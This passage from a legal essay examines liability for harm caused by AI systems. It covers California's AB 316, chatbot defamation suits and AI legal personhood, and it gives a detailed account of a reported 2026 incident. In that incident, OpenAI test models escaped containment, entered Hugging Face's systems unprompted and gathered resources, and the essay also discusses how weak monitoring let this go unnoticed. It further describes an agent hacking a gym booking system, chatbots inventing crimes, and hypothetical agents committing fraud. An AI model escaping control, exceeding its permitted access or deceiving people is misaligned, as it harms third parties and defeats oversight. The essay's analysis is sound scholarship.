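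Parity is less secure on the question of wrongdoing. If an employee carelessly misstates the policy, the airline is liable however well it trained its staff. For the chatbot, Rivers had to find that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care, and explained that finding only briefly. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was using. A company that produced test results and a record of correcting errors quickly would have a much better defence. Rivers's comparison with an ordinary web page does not address that defence, because a person normally wrote the mistake on the page, while a chatbot can produce a false sentence that nobody wrote or approved.

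The decision is a modest precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats it as an incremental extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also argued that its contract terms protected it, but lost that point because it never gave the tribunal a copy.

### What California's law bars

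The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis prepared for California's legislators, cites Air Canada's argument as an attempt to blame the AI. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such an argument, but California banned it anyway. The governor approved the ban, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

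The law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. That includes deployers and even a private person who gives an agent a task. The definition of AI is also broad. It covers search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

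Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". All other defences remain, so a developer can still offer evidence that its system did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, such as a deployer who switched off a safety feature. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that legislators clarified this in September 2025. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would otherwise exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

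The barred argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final version, the bill seeks to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. Yet the law expressly lets them present evidence on foreseeability.

The two fit together if the ban is mainly about independent causes. Under California tort law, an independent event can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. If a builder leaves a gate unlocked and a stranger sets fire to the site, the builder may argue that the arsonist caused the damage. A company can no longer treat its AI's decision as an independent event of this kind. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, and its lawyers will probably use much the same facts to do so.

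The ban should also stop companies from arguing that their AI was like an employee on a private errand. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the owners of a "rogue" AI might try this argument. Companies would be most tempted to use it when no user gave the harmful instruction, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Why barring a defence does not create a claim

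The California Legislature's analysis gives the example of XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips several recommended safety checks and does not properly test how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software comes to an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. She can prove that XYZ was careless and that its carelessness led to her injuries. XYZ cannot defend itself by saying that the software decided on its own to accelerate.

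Now suppose that XYZ carried out every recommended check, including tests on closed roads, and nobody can discover why the car accelerated. XYZ still isn't allowed to blame the software, but it doesn't need to, because the pedestrian has to prove that XYZ failed to take reasonable care and she can't. If a human driver had accelerated into a closed road for no good reason, the pedestrian would have had little trouble proving carelessness. AB 316 therefore leaves her worse off than the victim of a human driver, unless she can show that the software was a defective product. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated it as an open question whether courts would regard AI applications as products.

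TechNet objected that the bill risked creating strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability, and the example of the pedestrian supports this. The bill would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, even complained that the state ought to have a liability regime for AI and that this bill would not create one.

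AB 316 may save time in court. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, argued that technology companies could otherwise spend years litigating the defence, using motions and appeals to put pressure on victims. The institute had told legislators that the median appeal in California takes about a year and a half, not counting the trial. But the saving will be small if the Assembly committee was right that the defence would probably have failed. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought the bill might increase the courts' workload by encouraging more people to sue.

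The law firm Baker Botts likewise thinks courts would probably have reached the same result without the law. It advises companies to vet their AI suppliers, document how they deploy AI, and allocate responsibility clearly in their contracts. These steps may prevent some accidents, and the documents would also help a careful company defeat a claim like the pedestrian's.

### The law's first appearance in court

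At least one plaintiff has invoked AB 316. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man with bipolar disorder who used ChatGPT in 2025, when it ran on the model GPT-4o. His lawyers allege that the chatbot affirmed his religious delusions over several weeks, and that this led him to attempt suicide. They cite the law to prevent OpenAI from arguing that GPT-4o autonomously caused his injuries.

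The complaint also describes California law as making whoever developed, modified or operated an AI responsible for the resulting harm. That overstates AB 316, which only limits what a defendant may argue. Lines's lawyers rely on more than AB 316, and their first claim is strict liability for a defective design. They argue that GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that its risks outweighed its benefits. They will have to prove at least one of these and persuade the court that GPT-4o is a product.

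Lines was also harmed before the law took effect, and its text does not address earlier harm, so OpenAI could argue that the law does not apply to his case. Lines could answer that the law governs what a defendant may argue in court, and that he sued in 2026.

No court appears to have ruled on AB 316 yet, but courts may soon have more opportunities. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that a San Francisco judge was handling about two dozen lawsuits over harm linked to ChatGPT, and that lawyers expected at least 50. But other questions may decide those cases. The California Legislature's analysis found that companies facing such claims had instead relied on the constitutional right to free speech, on the federal law protecting online platforms (Section 230), or on the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence or a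 defect.

### Whether victims should be able to sue the AI

The opposite approach is to make the AI legally responsible. A legislature could give AI systems legal personality, so that they could own property and victims could sue them. The European Parliament suggested in its 2017 resolution on robotics that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected the idea as unnecessary two years later.

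The case for it rests on a comparison with companies, which can hold money and appear in court despite having no minds or bodies. If an AI could do the same, the victim would have an obvious defendant without having to work out whether the developer, the deployer or the user was to blame. Legal personhood might also help the timber supplier, who could not hold the accounts firm vicariously liable because the firm's agent was not a legal person. If the agent were one, and a court could find that it had acted wrongly, the firm might have to pay for the agent's mistake as it would for a bookkeeper's.

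The comparison with companies has limits. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, points out that people create companies and oversee their daily conduct, so a company's obligations lead back to human decisions. An AI that acts autonomously may lack that connection.

A more practical objection is that a victim who wins against an AI may collect nothing. As the Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor, an AI has no bank account or liability insurance. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person, solely responsible for its advice, Moffatt would have had a valid claim for C$650.88 against a defendant with no money, and the airline would have kept the full fares. Michael Duffy, an academic lawyer quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, warns for this reason against changes that would let those who profit from AI escape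 liability for the harm it does.

Supporters of legal personality can reply that the law could require an AI to hold capital or insurance before it acts. Companies without money of their own raise the same problem, and in some industries the law already requires them to carry insurance. Suppose every agent that pays invoices had to hold £100,000. If the accounts firm's agent sent the timber supplier's £20,000 to a stranger, the supplier could recover all of it from the agent, provided the agent was liable for the mistake.

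But the capital requirement could also limit compensation. Suppose a fault causes the agent to misdirect 50 payments of £20,000 in one night. The suppliers have lost £1 million, and if the agent is the only defendant, each receives £2,000. Had a careless bookkeeper made the same mistakes, the suppliers could have claimed the full amount from the firm, which would have its own assets and insurance to draw on. Insurance with a higher limit would narrow the difference, but the firm or the developer would have to pay the premiums, since the agent has no other source of money. And anyone who released an agent without the required cover would again leave its victims with a defendant that has no money.

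The shortfall disappears if the firm remains liable alongside its agent. But then the law could simply make the firm liable for the agent's mistakes, as it is for an employee's, and require it to insure against them, which is what the European experts proposed. Neither step requires the agent to be a legal person, so a court would not have to decide which of a model's thousands of running copies to sue.

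## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and, without being told to, entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident tests whether the law can hold anybody responsible when no person chose the act that caused the harm. Air Canada had at least chosen to let a chatbot answer its customers' questions.

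### What Hugging Face lost and what it asked for

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The company detected them early the following week and announced the break-in on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models. Hugging Face had notified law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible.

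OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and traced the break-in to its own models the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. For about a week, Hugging Face could not name the party it had a claim against. OpenAI could lawfully have kept quiet for longer. California and New York require large AI companies to report safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion, as Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

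The immediate harm was limited. Hugging Face had to bring in outside investigators, rebuild machines and replace credentials, and its staff worked around the clock. Its disclosure did not say how much this cost. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. TechSpot pointed out that the records would probably reveal how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened.

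Delangue wanted the $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences, so the figure was not an estimate of the loss. The request was not a threat to sue either. In an interview on 31 July, which Novak (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Delangue called the attack a crime but described his company as "a tiny startup with like 200 people" that had neither the legal resources nor the will for a court case.

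Public officials were more willing to act. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and those of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve all documents about the break-in and any earlier ones, and to stop running tests of this kind until it could show they were safe. They warned that courts can penalise a company that lets such evidence disappear. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. California, which had not signed the letter, sued OpenAI in November. The company replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

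Anthropic disclosed in April that its model Mythos had also gained unauthorised access while in internal use. It found out when the model emailed a researcher. At the end of July, Anthropic published the results of an internal audit prompted by OpenAI's admission. Delangue said that OpenAI was not the only company responsible for recent attacks.

### If an employee had done it

Suppose the intruder had been a human security tester on OpenAI's staff. She is given a hard hacking exercise in a sealed laboratory, gets stuck, and breaks into Hugging Face over a weekend to copy the answers, which the models were also trying to get. Hugging Face could sue her, but she probably couldn't pay for the investigation and repairs, so it would want to sue OpenAI as her employer.

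An employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs within the scope of employment. Under a common American test, an act is within the scope if it is the kind of work the employee was hired to do, happens roughly when and where that work is done, and is meant at least partly to serve the employer. Under California's broader test, an act is within the scope if it grew out of the work or was a typical risk of the employer's business. Under either test, a delivery driver who speeds to finish a round is acting within the scope of employment, but one who parks the van to burgle a house is not.

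The tester's case falls between those of the two drivers. Hugging Face would argue that OpenAI hired her to break into software, that she was working on an exercise it had set, and that any company employing hackers should expect one to attack the wrong target occasionally. OpenAI would answer that it had confined her to the laboratory and gained nothing from the break-in, because copied answers ruin a test of ability. Confining her would not be a complete defence, since employers could otherwise escape liability by forbidding all wrongdoing. Hugging Face would probably win in California. If it lost, it would still have a good claim against the tester, but she would have no money to pay it, and parity would not entitle the victim of an AI agent to anything better.

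Unlike employees, the models have no private life, so they can hardly go on a private errand in the ordinary sense. Yet OpenAI found that some of the agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting whatever might be useful to the group. A court that had to find an intention to serve the employer would struggle with this behavior. California's test, which is based on typical risks, is easier to apply to software because it doesn't depend on motive. OpenAI said in its own announcement that it expected such incidents to become more common as models improve, which would help Hugging Face under that test.

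But a court is unlikely to reach these questions, because American law, like English law, treats a computer program as a tool, not as someone who can commit a wrong. The European experts' Finding 18 would have removed this obstacle by making OpenAI liable for its models as it is for its staff. Courts would still have needed some version of the scope test to keep OpenAI from being liable for more than an employer is.

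### Hacking laws and the missing state of mind

Without vicarious liability, Hugging Face has to show that OpenAI itself did something wrong, and hacking laws are the obvious place to start. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can sue. California's equivalent, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes access to it.

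Hugging Face would have to prove that the access took place, that it had not permitted it, that it suffered a loss, and that OpenAI had the required state of mind. OpenAI's statements largely establish the first two, and the bills for the investigation would show a loss. The state of mind would be much harder to prove. OpenAI's staff knew that they were running hacking tests with reduced safeguards, but according to the company, nobody made the connection between its models and Hugging Face until 20 July, after the break-in had ended.

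One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its working notes that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". If the human tester had written that in her notebook, it would be close to a confession, and a court could attribute her knowledge to OpenAI if she was acting within the scope of her job. The agent's note is useful evidence of what happened, but no established rule treats a program's output as the knowledge of the company running it.

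A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is testing the claim anyway in a suit it filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI is responsible for their conduct. It cites AB 316, California's ban on blaming the AI, but that law doesn't prove that OpenAI knew anything. To show knowledge, LASST alleges that OpenAI was aware that hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

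Some evidence supports the allegation. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent with internet access it should not have had, and the company opened a security investigation on 5 July. OpenAI says the leaders of that investigation did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. Even if they had, knowing that agents can get online is different from knowing that they are inside another company's systems. The evidence points more to carelessness than to knowledge, unless the court treats ignoring a warning as a form of knowledge.

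Hugging Face would receive nothing if LASST won its case, because Hugging Face is not a party and LASST has asked only for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not give private claimants damages, and the injury it claims is the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack.

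### Product liability when nothing was sold

Under strict product liability, Hugging Face would not need to prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. It would still have to prove that a product was defective when the producer supplied it, and that the defect injured a person or damaged property. But OpenAI had not supplied anything. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but OpenAI had loosened its safeguards for the test, so this was not the version customers use.

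If a carmaker's prototype rolls off the test track and hits a cyclist, the cyclist would normally sue for careless testing rather than under product liability, because the carmaker has not yet sold the car. Product liability leaves out AI models that a developer uses only internally for the same reason. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists internal deployment among the limits of product liability, along with some kinds of open-source release. This limit is serious if developers keep their most capable models to themselves for months, because strict liability then begins only after some of the riskiest work is over.

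European law would not have helped either, because companies cannot claim under the new Product Liability Directive. The recent incidents have revived the European debate over AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that the debate now extends to harm during testing, before commercial deployment.

### Carelessness in testing

Negligence is the most promising claim. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI ran or supervised the tests carelessly, and that this caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. It would not need to show that anyone intended or knew of the break-in.

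There is considerable evidence that OpenAI was careless. It ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its public models, because it wanted to measure the full hacking ability of the models being tested. That made isolating the test environment more important, and the state attorneys general accuse the company of never confirming that the isolation worked. OpenAI resumed testing after the July investigation without realising what the earlier warnings meant. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody monitored models under evaluation by default. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in came eight days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems, and by then Hugging Face had removed them and announced the intrusion.

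OpenAI can reply that it isolated the models, that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and that it needs such tests to decide which safeguards a model requires. Experts disagree about how much more it could have done. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that the environment was not truly sealed off and that nuclear engineers work to a very different standard of safety. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought companies should build better containment, but that even best practice might not be enough.

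If Wildeford is right, a model will someday harm someone after its developer took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of it. The victim's negligence claim would fail, but if a human tester had done the same thing within the scope of her job, a claim against her employer would succeed.

Hugging Face's case also looks strong partly because OpenAI investigated itself and published what it found. LASST's complaint makes its case against OpenAI by quoting the company's own account of the test, and other developers will notice this. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages AI companies from looking for and reporting risks, even though society depends on them to discover those risks. A victim of a less forthcoming developer might have to sue before learning whether the developer had been careless.

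Hugging Face may find it harder to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care than to prove that OpenAI was careless. Most of what Hugging Face lost was money and staff time, and American courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for pure economic loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that had lost income when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area. Hugging Face could argue that a machine it had to rebuild counts as damaged property, but a court might not agree, and the argument would not obviously cover the cost of replacing credentials. Someone who hacks a computer on purpose can't rely on this limit, because the hacking laws require intruders to pay the cost of responding.

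To close this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into another company's computers fits that description, but an accounting agent miscopying a number does not, so the change would not help the timber supplier.

### Treating the break-in as evidence of carelessness

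Making developers strictly liable would be the most direct way to help Hugging Face. But in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says that American courts are unlikely to do this under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for activities such as blasting with explosives, which remain dangerous however careful people are, and they often consider an activity's value to the community. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues that strict liability should apply to advanced AI.

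Calo thinks claimants will have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is harder to show while nobody has settled what reasonable safety practice is. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. But Ramakrishnan would make carelessness easier to prove by borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability law. If a new television bursts into flames while its owner is watching it, a jury may infer that the set was defective even if the fire destroyed the part that failed. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer in a similar way that an AI developer was careless.

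The proposed doctrine would apply when a model behaves much as a person does when committing a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong), or when it clearly falls short of the safe performance that people may legitimately expect. In either situation, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Ordinarily, an American judge can end a case before trial if the claimant has no evidence on an essential point. Hugging Face could rely on the break-in itself as evidence. The pedestrian hit by a car that accelerated into a closed road could likewise rely on the car's behavior, though the claim against the careful software company XYZ would otherwise fail.

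If the case reaches a jury, XYZ could still win by showing its records of testing on closed roads and persuading the jurors that it had done enough. The doctrine therefore gives victims less protection than they would have if a human employee had harmed them, since an employer can't escape liability by proving that it supervised the employee well. It still seems fairer to make the developer explain a break-in than to make the victim guess at the cause, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own testing. Jurors who see an injured person and a rich company may find carelessness whatever the records show, which would amount to strict liability, but that risk exists in every negligence trial.

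Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, thinks courts can already do something similar. Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to examine the "black box", the inner workings of an AI that even its makers may not understand. For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that without examining the car's data. If Lior is right, some victims don't need to wait for courts to adopt a new doctrine.

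The inference is convincing for the red light because a car should be able to stop at one, and a failure to stop usually means that somebody did a poor job. It is less secure for a break-in by a model under test, because if containment sometimes fails even at careful companies, a failure is weaker evidence that this company was careless. OpenAI could cite Anthropic's incidents to argue that such failures happen to everyone. Hugging Face could answer that the whole industry has been careless, and American courts have long accepted that an entire trade can fall below a reasonable standard.

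The answers matter more because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, although experts say American law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that essential gaps remain, especially in the liability of model developers.

### A gym class in Australia

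Axios also describes an incident in Australia, which differs because a user had set the task. He asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer to make room.

Asking for a place in a full class is an ordinary request, since people cancel all the time. If the man had asked a friend, and the friend had hacked the gym, the friend would be liable. The man ordinarily would not be, unless he had known of the plan or encouraged it. When an AI agent does the hacking, nobody takes the friend's place as a defendant. The man would become a realistic defendant if the agent had told him it could get around the booking limit and he had approved, because he would then have knowingly caused the intrusion.

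OpenAI had developed the models, deployed them and given them their task, so Hugging Face knew whom to blame once OpenAI came forward. In the gym case, the blame could fall on the company that made the model, the one that built the agent, the one that hosted it, or the user. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Dividing the responsibility is even harder if the agent runs on an open model that anyone can download and alter.

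Unlike OpenAI's prototype, a consumer agent is already in public use, so the customer could at least argue that somebody had supplied a defective product. But she has lost only a place in a class, and that loss is purely economic and far too small to justify a lawsuit. She would be in much the same position if a human had hacked the gym. If an agent had instead taken a patient's place on a surgical waiting list, the delay might have caused physical injury. The patient would then have a loss that negligence law readily compensates, and a reason to find out which of the companies had been careless.

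## Defamation and fraud by AI, where the law asks for a guilty mind

Hugging Face would struggle to use the hacking laws against OpenAI because those laws require knowledge or intent. Several much older claims have similar requirements. In deceit, the civil claim for fraud, the victim must prove that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and intended the victim to rely on it. False imprisonment requires intent to confine someone.

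Under American defamation law, a private person who sues over a false statement generally has to show that the publisher was at least careless about the truth. A public figure has to show that the publisher acted with "actual malice", which means knowing the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, with or without spite.

If a salesman has seen the bill for a van's crash repairs and tells a buyer that the van has never been in a crash, the dealership is ordinarily liable for his fraud, even if its owner knew nothing about it. If an AI sales agent tells the buyer the same thing, the buyer has to find a human who knew it was false, and there may not be one.

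### The invented embezzlement

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 on a false accusation by ChatGPT. The facts here come from *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that it could not open documents online, but after several more attempts it produced a summary. According to this summary, the lawsuit accused the foundation's treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzlement.

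Walters is a radio host, and the lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl worked this out within an hour and a half. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the court ruled for the company without a trial, for three separate reasons.

The first was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had just told him that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl did not believe the summary in the end.

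The second was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that it was careless to release a chatbot known to make things up. The court answered that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI then could not run a language model at all, "no matter the care it took". As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, which he could hardly do without proving even carelessness.

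The third reason was that Walters admitted he had suffered no harm. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Suppose Riehl had asked a human research assistant, who said he couldn't open the file and then invented its contents. Walters would probably still have lost, since Riehl would have disbelieved the story and Walters would have suffered no harm. On those points, the use of an AI left Walters no worse off. But the assistant would have known he was making the accusation up, and American courts accept fabrication as evidence of actual malice. ChatGPT's fabrication was not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew. A victim with real losses could therefore lose a suit against OpenAI that she would have won against the assistant.

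Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to draw many lessons from, but sees two worrying implications for later victims. If general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. And if courts judge carelessness by industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard, because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

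### Victims with losses to prove

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much better case than Walters had. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) recounts that the company noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. They had read in the AI-written summary above Google's search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but there had been no lawsuit.

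Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It appears to be a private figure, so it should only have to prove carelessness, and it can identify specific losses, including a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. According to the law blog post *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had asked too late to move it. By then, the parties had spent much of a year disputing which court should hear the case. The same delay could have happened in a suit against a newspaper, so it isn't specific to AI.

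If a Google employee had written the summary, Wolf River could point to the employee's failure to check it. Since no employee did, Wolf River has to show that Google was careless in building or supervising the system, which Walters failed to do with OpenAI. But Wolf River's executives also tried to correct the error with Google's tools, without success. A complaint can give the people at a company a chance to learn that a statement is false, and what they do afterwards is ordinary human conduct.

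Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google depends heavily on this point. Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing in Delaware over 22 false statements that Google's AI products allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had shot a man in the leg. The parties accept for now that he is a public figure. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

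Adams explained that a plaintiff suing an organisation must prove that the people there who were responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, those people would include the reporter and the editor, but there is very little case law on who they are for a chatbot. Starbuck says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the falsehoods, and the people responsible read them and did nothing, he may be able to prove actual malice. Adams had not seen the letters, but at this stage Delaware law required only that the claim be possible.

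Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated text admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. An earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) dismissed such admissions as red herrings and gave more weight to the allegation that Google kept publishing after its executives and lawyers knew. That seems right, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal record could also invent an admission of bias by its maker.

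A complaint can make the company aware of a falsehood, but that knowledge is at best a partial substitute for a human liar's state of mind. It comes too late for harm done before the complaint, and a chatbot may invent something new each time. Google can't learn from a letter about a false conviction that its model will next invent a shooting, though a jury might think it reckless to let the model keep answering questions about the same man.

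Neither Wolf River nor Starbuck appears to have won damages from Google so far. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely placed him at the January 2021 US Capitol riot. He settled that case in August 2025 and later advised the company on AI, according to Particle News' *Robby Starbuck sues Google alleging AI defamed him with fabricated crimes*. Because the case settled, it gives later victims no ruling to rely on.

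Courts elsewhere may find such cases easier. In June 2026 a Munich court held that Google's AI summaries are the company's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to fraudulent schemes, and Google had not corrected them after a formal demand, according to ASIS (2026). Google is contesting the ruling.

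In Canada, a defamation claimant ordinarily doesn't have to prove that the publisher was at fault, although a publisher can defend itself by showing that it reported responsibly on a matter of public interest. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) reports that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender and allegedly caused him to lose a concert. If Canadian law governs his claim, he may not have to show what anyone at Google knew. He would then be close to parity because his claim, like that of the timber supplier who sued for the contract price, would not depend on a guilty mind.

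### How a defrauded stranger ends up with no claim

Writing to the company does little for a fraud victim, who usually discovers the lie after the money has gone. Ramakrishnan uses fraud to explain the "remedial black-hole problem", in which almost everyone would agree that a victim deserves compensation from an AI developer but the law provides none. A user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent decides on its own to defraud an innocent person. Suppose it sells a retired teacher $40,000 of nonexistent goods, and the developer had carelessly failed to test whether the model would lie to make money.

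If a human employee had made the sale, the teacher could sue him for deceit. She could also sue his employer, because he was selling on its behalf. With the agent, her claims fail one after another:

1. She cannot sue the agent, or hold the user or the developer vicariously liable for it, because it is not a legal person.
2. She cannot sue the user or the developer for deceit, because neither knew about the lie.
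3. She can show that the developer was careless, but her loss is purely economic, and developers generally owe strangers no duty to avoid causing such losses.

The classic authority for the last point is *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931. A firm of accountants carelessly audited a client's books, and a lender who relied on the report lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared that one slip could otherwise expose accountants to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. The rule has exceptions where the parties have a contract, the defendant invited the claimant's reliance, or they have some other special relationship. The teacher has none of these with the developer.

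In *Ultramares*, Cardozo sent the lender's separate fraud claim back for trial because a jury might find that the accountants had vouched for figures they did not genuinely believe. The teacher can't make that argument against a developer that had never heard of the goods.

Ramakrishnan shows how odd the result is by imagining a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and starts making intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets, and someone who buys shares on its advice loses money. The trader owes nothing, even if it was foreseeable that someone would listen. Most people would see a great difference between this trader and a company that carelessly releases an agent that cheats people, but the rule on economic loss treats them alike.

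The problem also arises with non-financial harm. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a shop uses an AI agent to catch shoplifters by locking the doors or having robots take hold of them. The developer has not tested the agent properly, and it detains a customer who has done nothing suspicious. If a human guard had done this, she could sue him and the shop for false imprisonment. She has no such claim against the developer, because it did not intend to confine her and most courts don't recognise a duty to avoid carelessly imprisoning people. She could sue the developer for negligence if a robot broke her wrist, but not for the hour she spent locked in.

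Both victims may have a stronger claim against the business that used the agent. Courts can often order a business to return money it obtained through a false statement, even if its owner believed the statement. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a company can owe its customers a duty of care over what its chatbot tells them. The shop owner installed a machine to confine people, and the customer could argue that this is all the intention she needs to prove. The liability gap therefore matters most when the business has no money left, or when the agent cheated someone who was never the business's customer. In those cases, the developer is likely to be the only defendant worth suing.

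### Three ways to fill the hole

One solution is to treat the agent's actions as if a human had taken them and hold a company vicariously liable. The teacher would then recover her money from the company, as she would if a salesman had cheated her. Some scholars, including Ayres and Balkin, doubt that AI agents have intentions. Ramakrishnan answers that an agent able to pursue goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. On this view, a court could readily treat a model that hires a hitman as having committed an intentional tort.

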